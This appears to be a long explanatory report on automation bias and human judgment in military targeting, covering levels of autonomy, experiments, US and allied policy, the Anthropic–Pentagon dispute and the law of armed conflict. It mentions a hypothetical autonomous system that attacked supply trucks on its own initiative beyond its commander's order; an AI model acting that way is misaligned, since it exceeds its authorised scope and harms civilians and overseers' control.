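|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
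| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped participants before a breakdown but tended to make them worse at doing the task by hand afterwards. Workload fell, which would be a benefit, but the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on awareness was significant but mixed, since it fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

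These scores can't show whether the loss is steady, because ranks record the order of results, not the distance between them. Suppose accuracy after a breakdown falls as automation increases, from 90 per cent to 88 and then 40 in one experiment, and from 90 to 65 and then 40 in another. If all the differences are statistically significant, both experiments score −1, although almost all of the loss in the first came at the last step.

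The experiments did not measure judgment directly either. An operator can know exactly where a truck is and be ready to fly the drone by hand without considering whether anyone should attack the truck. The experiments also needed a participant at the controls who could take over. There may be no such person at levels 4 and 5, so the results apply mainly to the first three levels.

### Is there a point where the loss becomes sharp?

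Onnasch and her colleagues noticed that the harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. They looked separately at six experiments that covered this change. The score for performance after the automation failed was −0.90 in those six, compared with −0.34 for all the experiments that measured it.

They suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation, which helps them when the automation fails. If this is right, the sharpest drop comes early in Annett and Giordano's table, when software starts to recommend what to do. That happens at level 2, and arguably at level 1, since their assistive systems also make recommendations. A commander could lose more judgment by going from a labelled picture to a ranked list of plans than by later letting the machine carry out the top plan.

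The evidence for the boundary is thin, however. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the average comes from just two scores, −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of them, which compared three aids for supervising an automated process. Onnasch and her colleagues also found the pattern by searching the results afterwards for something that might explain the differences, and such searches can turn up patterns by chance.

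The meta-analysis casts doubt on the popular remedy of choosing a medium level of automation. It found no level below which people could have the benefits without any of the drawbacks, and concluded that each step up seemed to bring some extra risk. That supports the simple reading of Annett and Giordano's table, as far as ranked results can.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study how people run nuclear plants and other complex systems, doubt that these findings apply to trained staff. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

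Three of the four studies measured how aware people were of the situation, and none of those found that awareness fell as automation increased. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, tested what happened after the automation broke down, and it found no effect. In the experiment with military personnel, people performed worse with more automation even while it was working, which is the opposite of the usual result. Onnasch and her colleagues had checked whether expertise changed the pattern and found no sign that it did, but only three of their experiments involved experts.

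In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, in which licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation. The experiment did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance when something failed.

Wickens and colleagues reply that this was the wrong failure to study, because the automation did not fail. The automation was a computerized aid that guided crews through procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant did not close, so it could reasonably have helped the crews deal with the valve. In the drone example, the equivalent would be testing whether target-recognition software helps an operator after an engine fault, when the worry is that the software might mistake a pipe truck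 for a launcher.

They also object that awareness was measured by asking crews how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each version of the experiment had only eight crews, which may have been too few to detect a difference. When the crews rated their own experience, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

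The objection about the valve is strong enough that the nuclear experiment can't count as a refutation. But evidence about professionals is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether their effect holds in complex, real work. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested military officers deciding whom to attack.

### One drone at several levels

Some critics object to the idea of levels itself, and their objection would apply even if the experiments all agreed. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which had reviewed the Patriot shootdowns seven years earlier, advised against using levels of autonomy at all. A paper by Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) went further and, according to Pittman, argued that separate levels are meaningless at best and dangerous at worst. Critics often complain that a single number doesn't show which part of a task the machine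 is doing.

Two invented drones looking for the truck show why this matters.

| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The drone plans its own search within set limits (level 4) | A pilot steers |
| Identification | Software draws a box and an analyst decides (level 1) | Software alone decides what is a launcher (level 4) |
| Choice of action | The commander decides unaided | The commander decides unaided |
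| Firing | A crew fires | A crew fires |

With drone A, an analyst looks at the truck and decides what it is, but nobody does this with drone B, so the commander may think carefully about how to attack a truck that is carrying only irrigation pipe. Neither way of giving each drone a single score reflects this difference. If the highest number counts, both drones are at level 4. If manual work counts as zero and the four functions are averaged, drone A scores 1.25 and drone B scores 1, which makes drone A look like the greater threat to human judgment.

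Airlines ran into a similar difficulty. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report which found that several airlines had begun with a strict ladder of levels for cockpit automation. But pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't form a ladder. After some experience, the airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop for the oil industry, a software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone there had found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

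David Kaber, whose experiments are among the 18, takes a position between the two camps. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account of his 2018 paper, he accepts that results vary between experiments and that the models may not describe how people behave in complex systems. He would still keep levels but make them more detailed, because designers find them useful and have nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that more detail won't fix a faulty concept, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust it.

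Pittman defends levels on different grounds, arguing that they show how much a system can do without human direction and let people compare systems. Even critics who distinguish only between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems are using two levels. The difference matters to soldiers facing an unfamiliar enemy drone, because jamming its radio link may stop it if it needs a pilot but not if it can finish the attack alone. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns.

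The two sides disagree partly because they use levels for different purposes. Pittman uses them to label what a machine can do unaided, which can be helpful. Annett and Giordano use them to predict how carefully a person will think, and levels are much less useful for that.

### Other ways to grade a system

One alternative is to grade each function separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues did. Slides hosted by NASA apply this to equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For assessing the situation, the equipment can show all nearby aircraft (a low level) or only the most threatening one (a high level). For choosing what to do, it can give options, such as climbing or turning left, or a single instruction to climb.

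This grid shows a comparison that a single ladder can't handle. One device hides all but one aircraft and offers no advice, while another shows every aircraft and suggests two manoeuvres. Onnasch and her colleagues acknowledged that they had no way to rank such pairs, and none of their 18 experiments included one. The same problem arises with targeting software. A program that shows analysts only the vehicles it classifies as suspicious belongs at level 1, and one that shows every vehicle and suggests two plans belongs at level 2. Yet the first may leave analysts with less to judge, because they never learn about the vehicles it left out.

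In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) propose sorting systems by what they are and what armed forces use them for. Their categories include software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, weapons that guide themselves over the last stretch, fully autonomous weapons, swarms, and tools for logistics or paperwork. They argue that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. For instance, the worry that a ranked list narrows a commander's choices doesn't obviously apply to a missile that follows a vehicle an operator has already picked.

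Sorting by type is also difficult because one product can contain several types. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that gathers data from satellites, radars and social media posts. Its software recognizes objects in pictures and searches text for intelligence. Palantir says it can also alert users when conditions they have set are met and answer questions in plain language. Someone who reads an alert relies on a rule that a colleague wrote, while someone who asks a question relies on a trained model's answer. Giving the whole platform one type would hide that difference, as would giving it one level.

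A proposal from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology sets limits according to where in the armed forces people use a system. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, consider AI agents and distinguish four kinds of use:

| Use | What the agent may do | What stays with people |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Search and combine non-sensitive data fairly freely, then write reports | Any action that affects operational systems |
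| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios | Decisions by generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Connect information and propose courses of action | Approval by the operational commander |
| Tactical | Read live sensor data, raise alerts and make suggestions | Direct control of anything that affects weapons |

Under this scheme, the same software gets more freedom in a supply office than on a warship. That makes sense when the harm from a mistake depends on where it happens, and commanders don't have to agree on how autonomous a program is in the abstract. The design also requires human approval before any recommendation takes effect on operational systems or weapons, and it excludes autonomous attacks.

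But a mistake made at one echelon spreads to others. Even seemingly administrative work, such as keeping a database of sites up to date, affects targeting when planners use an old entry to choose targets, as they did at Minab. An agent that only writes strategic scenarios could likewise influence a whole campaign if every scenario assumed that the enemy would retreat. The Brazilian proposal is a design that hasn't been built or tested, so it offers no evidence on whether people would judge better at any echelon.

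Oliverio reports that Joseph Chapa, a witness at the congressional hearing in September 2026, argued that what matters is these systems' use of statistical inference, how they fail, and whether anyone can audit them. Two systems at the same level can differ greatly in these respects. Suppose one drone may attack only inside a marked area, and another only vehicles that a trained model recognizes as launchers. An engineer can read the first drone's boundary and test it at the edges, but the second drone's model provides no such boundary to check.

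How much a supervisor can help depends partly on how the system fails. An operator knows immediately that something is wrong when a camera goes blank, but gets no such warning when the software confidently mislabels a clear picture, even though the level of autonomy is the same. Task length also matters. Braga and colleagues cite research in which agents built on language models did much worse as tasks grew longer, so a program that is reliable for one step may need closer supervision over fifty.

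Grading a system by how it fails requires knowledge that people often don't have until something goes wrong. The Army knew before the 2003 war that Patriot misclassified objects in tests, but it could not have listed every way this might happen in Iraq. Such a grade would need revising after each new failure, whereas a level of autonomy can stay the same as long as the machine does the same jobs.

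### A rushed approval and a careful authorization

The clearest exceptions to a steady decline come from differences in how carefully people work. At level 2, an officer may have a few seconds to approve the top plan on a list. At level 4, a commander, a lawyer and an engineer may spend a whole morning on one mission, studying test results, choosing an empty area and setting a short time limit. Measured by effort, the level 4 team has exercised more judgment.

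But they have judged different things. The officer at level 2 at least sees a recent picture of the truck, while the group at level 4 never sees it. Which arrangement prevents more mistakes depends on what causes the mistakes. In an invented example, 1,000 proposed strikes would include 10 mistakes that careful planners could foresee, such as confusing tractors with tanks. Late changes, such as families arriving on the road, would cause another five mistakes in a quiet area or 30 in a busy one.

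The careful planners prevent 80 per cent of the 10 foreseeable mistakes and none of the late ones. The rushed officer catches 10 per cent of the foreseeable mistakes and 40 per cent of the late ones.

| Arrangement | Mistakes left, quiet area | Mistakes left, busy area |
|---|---|---|
| No human judgment | 15 | 40 |
| Rushed approval (level 2) | 12 | 27 |
| Careful authorization (level 4) | 7 | 32 |
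| Careful planning, then the same quick look | about 5 | about 20 |

In the quiet area, careful authorization at level 4 leaves fewer mistakes than rushed approval at level 2, the reverse of what we would expect from the levels of autonomy. In the busy area, level 2 leaves fewer mistakes, because most of the danger comes from events that nobody could have foreseen in the morning.

The simple claim is partly right, as the last row shows. If people plan with equal care, adding a human decision before each strike leaves fewer mistakes in both areas. But a headquarters that moves between levels rarely keeps everything else the same. If it adopts level 2 software to strike ten times as many targets, it may cut planning first, and its officers could exercise less judgment over each strike than a level 4 commander who authorizes one mission a day.

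## What do military rules require of the human?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike. Because the policy applies only to weapons, it does not cover most of the software at levels 1 and 2. The law of armed conflict applies at all five levels, but it sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify how close to the strike a person must make it.

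### Who selects the target?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon may carry out the rest of the attack. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further help once someone has activated it.

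A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so munitions sent to attack any tank in a marked valley would be autonomous. A drone that keeps following a vehicle its operator picked before the radio link failed would be semi-autonomous, even though no person controls its last few seconds of flight.

A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person can stop it. The directive's term for such a weapon is "operator-supervised", which corresponds to level 3.

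| Level | Category in the directive | Special approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, software separate from any weapon | Outside the directive | None |
| 1 and 2, functions built into a weapon | Semi-autonomous | None |
| 3 | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive uses |
| 4 | Autonomous | Yes, if it uses lethal or physical force |
| 5 | Autonomous | Yes, if it uses lethal or physical force |

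Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review for urgent military need.

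Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need the special approval if they target objects, not people. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and the Patriot crew that killed the two men in the Tornado in 2003 thought it was shooting at a missile.

### Does the directive keep a human in the loop?

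Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe the directive requires a human in the loop. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The central sentence of the text is a design rule requiring weapons that "allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. It does not require anyone to exercise that judgment before each attack. The phrase "in the loop" appears nowhere in the text, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further human input. The glossary defines "operating state" and "fielding", but not "appropriate".

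The official's statement is true if the loop includes the decision to switch the weapon on. But someone has to activate any weapon, so by that definition a level 5 system would also have a human in the loop.

People with very different views of the policy have read it the same way. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reported that the rewritten directive, which had grown from 15 pages to 24, still did not forbid developing or using such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks, and found that it had not radically changed the 2012 policy.

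The directive is deliberately vague. Michael Horowitz, who had the job of updating it in 2022 and co-authored the West Point study of cadets, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted it to adapt to new technology. A rule that a person must approve every shot would stop a ship from using automatic defences against a missile seconds away. But an inspector has little to measure under the flexible wording, because a commander who spends a morning studying a valley and one who copies last week's limits can both claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

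The directive is more demanding about what the weapon does. It aims to minimize "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The level 5 system that began attacking supply trucks on its own initiative may have caused such engagements. Its commander had ordered it to stop missile launches, and it is debatable whether that order expressed an intention to destroy trucks. The directive does not ban level 5, but a system that chooses its own categories of target would have trouble passing the review.

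### Why does targeting software escape the rule?

The directive does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software such as Maven helps a staff find and rank targets but does not fire weapons. It can propose a building as a target to an officer, who approves it and passes it to a ship's crew to strike with a cruise missile. Under the directive, the missile is at most a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected its target.

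By that test, the strike on the school at Minab involved all the human judgment the directive requires, because people chose the site and the missiles flew to it. The mistake came earlier, in an old database entry and a hurried target list, and the directive has no rules for either.

The exclusion isn't complete, because the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon can include identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking those already selected. Engineers who build software that draws boxes around trucks into an armed drone must test it under the directive, and the controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. Those requirements don't apply when an analyst runs the same software in an office. A lawyer might also argue that a targeting program is part of a weapon system, since the Pentagon's dictionary includes the related equipment a weapon needs in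 its definition of that term.

Weaker guidance covers software in general. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2021 memo added six tenets on responsible use, including monitoring systems after release. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked how well 10 AI projects followed the tenets. The projects included tools for recognizing targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

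Most of the teams had taken at least first steps, but officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Before approving an autonomous weapon, senior reviewers must confirm that a monitoring regime exists. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

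Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the audit shows that a project team can leave the tenets out of its requirements, which a team building an autonomous weapon could not do with the directive.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill could narrow the gap by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This would extend the directive's phrase about weapons to planning, where levels 1 and 2 operate. According to NOTUS, the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve. As of June 2026, it had not reached the Senate floor.

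### New doctrine in April, a deadline in June

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose what to attack. The doctrine covers the whole targeting process, so it applies to decision support as well as weapons. The Pentagon has not published this version, and what is publicly known about it comes from Bloomberg reporters who reviewed it.

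The new doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with people initiating actions. A chapter on the future predicts that AI will initiate them while people monitor, which is level 3. According to The Straits Times, it also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Such systems would be level 4 or 5. These passages are forecasts and do not authorize anyone to use such a weapon.

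Other parts of the doctrine, however, warn against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and keep commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has influenced, but does not provide them. It suggests that AI could confirm information about a target by comparing data from several platforms. This would help if the platforms gathered their data independently, but it would have done little at Minab if they had all relied on the same outdated entry.

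A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years and drew on exercises and wargames.

On 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. His order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI. It also requires their AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't require a person to approve an attack beforehand. A person who watches six drones and can call off an attack meets it, and so perhaps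 does one who corrects the system after a bad strike.

The memorandum separately orders a policy on how agencies govern AI in all national security systems. That policy could cover decision support more easily than a directive on weapons can.

The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the order might radically change the American approach (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Horowitz was less worried, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law. Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions and noted that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026).

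Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He listed autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" as separate dangers, and asked who was responsible for limiting civilian harm from each. If the Pentagon addressed his questions, the new directive would cover software that the present one leaves out.

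The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the January 2023 text remains the public rule. The Pentagon may have finished a new directive without releasing it, since the public did not learn of the April doctrine for about two months.

Hegseth has proposed a separate command for drones and other uncrewed weapons, called the Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also gives dates for nominating a commander and creating careers in robotics. If those dates hold, the command will need a settled rule on levels 3 to 5 within a year.

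### Which level did Anthropic object to?

Anthropic supplies its AI model Claude to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force.

The company was therefore willing to work at levels 1 and 2, where Claude helps staff sort intelligence and identify points of interest, and objected to levels 4 and 5. Level 3 is harder to place, because if a supervisor can veto an attack but does not have to approve it, the machine has arguably made the final decision.

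Anthropic's two reasons also lead to different limits. An objection about reliability would no longer apply if the technology became good enough, and tests could help show when it had. The view that a person should always make the final decision would rule out level 4 however well the machine performed.

Pentagon officials say that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so the Pentagon's public position on current practice is close to Anthropic's. The two disagree about who should set future limits. In his memorandum, Trump sides firmly with the government. He directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at AI companies that want to restrict how the government uses their products.

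The government's view has some merit because elected leaders, unlike software suppliers, answer to voters for military policy. A commander also needs to know that a tool will not stop working during a battle. But a supplier may know better than its customer where its product fails, and if it sells a system for a job it considers unsafe, it shares some of the blame for the result.

Neither side's position protects judgment at level 2. Annett and Giordano argue in Breaking Defense (2026) that human approval of the final strike comes "far too late", because algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked the targets. An officer who approves a building that Maven has proposed as a target makes the final decision, so Anthropic's condition would allow this.

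### Britain, NATO, China and Israel

British policy is more explicit about when humans may be involved. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be real-time supervision, as at level 3, or operating limits that people set beforehand, as at level 4. Britain has also said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI applies across defence, so it covers decision support, which the American directive does not.

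The Financial Times has reported that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, according to 72news.ru, a Russian regional news site that gives no details. If "choose" means selecting a vehicle within limits that a commander has set, Britain's 2022 policy arguably permits it already.

In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI, including accountability, traceability and the ability to switch a system off. The principles apply to decision support as well as weapons. They are broad, and each member decides how to carry them out. None requires a person to approve a strike at a particular stage.

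China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them very narrowly as weapons that kill without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped, strike indiscriminately and learn in ways people did not expect. That definition would exclude everything at level 4 and any level 5 system with an off switch. China could therefore keep to this position and still build nearly every weapon that worries other governments.

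Israel does not appear to have published a directive comparable to the American Directive 3000.09. On paper, though, its military requires analysts to examine each target independently, which is more than the American directive requires at levels 1 and 2.

### What does the law ask of an attacker?

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever tools the attacker uses. Its main rules on targeting are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they accept that much of its core binds every country as customary law.

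Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids them to attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precautions make these two duties possible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give effective warning where circumstances allow.

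Suppose planners decide on Monday to destroy a railway bridge at 3 a.m. on Friday. Army supply trains use the bridge at night, and the planners expect two railway workers to be nearby. On Monday, they can choose a bomb of the right size and judge how much the army depends on the line.

Under the Protocol, however, an object is a military objective only if it meets the test "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the army switches to lorries on Wednesday, the bridge may no longer qualify. If a delayed passenger train with 150 people aboard is crossing at three o'clock, Monday's judgment about proportionality no longer holds. Verification, proportionality and the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful all depend on current facts. The choice of weapon depends on them much less.

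The treaty places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These are people, since a machine cannot owe a legal duty. But the law doesn't set when they must decide. Gunners have long fired at places they can't see, and a missile may fly for an hour after launch. A commander can therefore comply at level 4 if there is good reason to expect that the facts won't change before the strike.

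Software might track some of these facts more closely than people can. It could use a camera on the bomb to detect the passenger train and divert the attack. Proportionality is harder to automate because it compares civilian lives with military advantage, and the two have no common unit. A programmer could set a limit of five expected deaths, but someone would still have to judge whether five was excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying this bridge that night.

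The law applies equally at level 1. An officer who approves a recommended target has decided upon an attack and must do what is feasible to verify the target. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew under missile attack may have time only for a radio query, while a staff planning the first day of a war against fixed buildings can usually obtain a recent photograph. The UN mission faulted the United States on this duty to verify in the case of Minab.

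Countries that have joined the Protocol must also review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software counts. A country that thinks it doesn't could fully review a missile's legality but buy the program that proposes its targets without a legal review.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews. The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but the experts may recommend one, or something weaker.

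Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted countries to conclude one by the end of 2026. A General Assembly committee had also called for negotiations the month before, in a resolution supported by 163 states.

The convention works by consensus, so even one government can block what most of the others want. Russia argued in earlier rounds that existing law is enough, and the United States has preferred non-binding measures. Anews does not report what either country said at the November conference or who refused a mandate for a treaty.

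The Red Cross regretted the result and urged states to adopt binding rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have effects people cannot predict or that directly target human beings, and to restrict the rest. This would probably rule out level 5, where a system can change its own targets. It would also rule out some weapons at level 4, such as a munition that searches for soldiers, but would allow one that attacks radars or incoming missiles within strict limits. The proposal thus treats weapons with the same autonomy differently depending on what they attack, as the American directive does in its exemption for defensive systems.

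The new mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, not decision support. Earlier drafts from the expert group describe these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender and Maven would fall outside that description as long as a person orders the strike. The experts could widen it, but governments would find a broader text harder to agree on because many of them already use decision-support software.

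The clearest international text on decision support is a voluntary political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. It explicitly covers decision support systems and calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and the risk of automation bias.

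## Which measures keep human judgment effective?

The 2023 declaration recommends that states teach their personnel about automation bias, but a warning alone has little effect. The measures with the best experimental support require active participation, such as practising with a machine that fails or giving an answer before seeing the machine's. Most of that support comes from experiments with students and online volunteers. Measures against lost time and diffused responsibility are supported more by arithmetic and argument than by experiments.

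### Practising with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared warning people that a decision aid can fail with also letting them experience its failures. In the study, 24 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

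In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid fail. The two groups did about equally well the next time the aid missed a fault, so the students who had only been warned seem to have learned from one failure most of what the others had learned in training.

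The training did not help students catch wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of them ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did equally badly. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, by contrast, false diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch more closely for missed alarms. An analyst who has practised with software that misses launchers may therefore still be fooled when it marks a pipe truck as a launcher, and needs practice with both kinds of failure.

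*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Bahner's result if "prevent" means "eliminate". The students in her study took the test on the same day as the training, so it is unknown how long the training's effect lasted.

About a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. They may not have understood the readings, or they may have trusted the machine more than the readings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls automation bias "weak" when people don't consult contrary evidence within easy reach, and "strong" when they know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. Requiring reviewers to open a recent photograph helps only with weak bias.

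### Answering before the machine does

An analyst could write down what the truck is before the software shows its label. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice. The 199 online participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. A simulated AI identified it correctly 75 per cent of the time.

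In one forcing design, people answered first and could then revise. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, other participants got the advice and an explanation immediately, or no advice at all.

| Help given | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Advice with an explanation | 56% | 8% |
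| Advice with forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing undid nearly half of the damage that wrong advice caused. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

However, forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were correct about 72 per cent of the time with explanations and 67 per cent with forcing. If that small gap is real, forcing made people accept wrong advice less often but reject good advice more often. That makes sense when a wrong strike is worse than a missed launcher, but less sense for people like the West Point cadets, who seldom followed wrong advice anyway.

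When the AI was wrong, participants tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A headquarters that lets its analysts choose the screen they prefer may therefore end up with one that leaves them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept the AI's advice, helped mainly those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested such designs on people reviewing AI-made plans, found few significant differences in overreliance. Answering first also did little to protect participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments,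 who couldn't look at the symbol in the picture again. Answering first may help most when people can return to the evidence.

The form where analysts record their first answer, before they see the software's, should include the option "cannot tell". In three studies, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with AI advice declined to answer less often, although the advice was usually wrong. When no money was at stake, they answered more questions than people without AI and got fewer right. Much of the effect remained when people were offered small cash rewards for accuracy. If an analyst first writes "cannot tell" and is certain a minute later, a supervisor can see that the certainty came from the software.

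If a first answer takes two minutes, 1,000 recommendations take 2,000 minutes, which requires about three more reviewers on 12-hour shifts. Hiding the label is also difficult, because an analyst who sees this truck in the queue can infer that the software flagged it. The headquarters could mix in vehicles that the software had not flagged, but that would add still more work.

### Reasons can persuade without informing

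Explaining the software's advice may not keep human judgment effective, because people may take an explanation as a sign of competence without examining it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only its overall conclusion, and others also saw its conclusion from each source. The AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not predict accuracy.

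Participants who could see that the sources agreed followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy by making people accept more of the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is usually right, but they did not help people reject the AI's mistakes.

Three green ticks from different platforms, the kind of confirmation the Pentagon's new doctrine envisions, could likewise persuade an officer even if the platforms had not gathered their data independently. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate results only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

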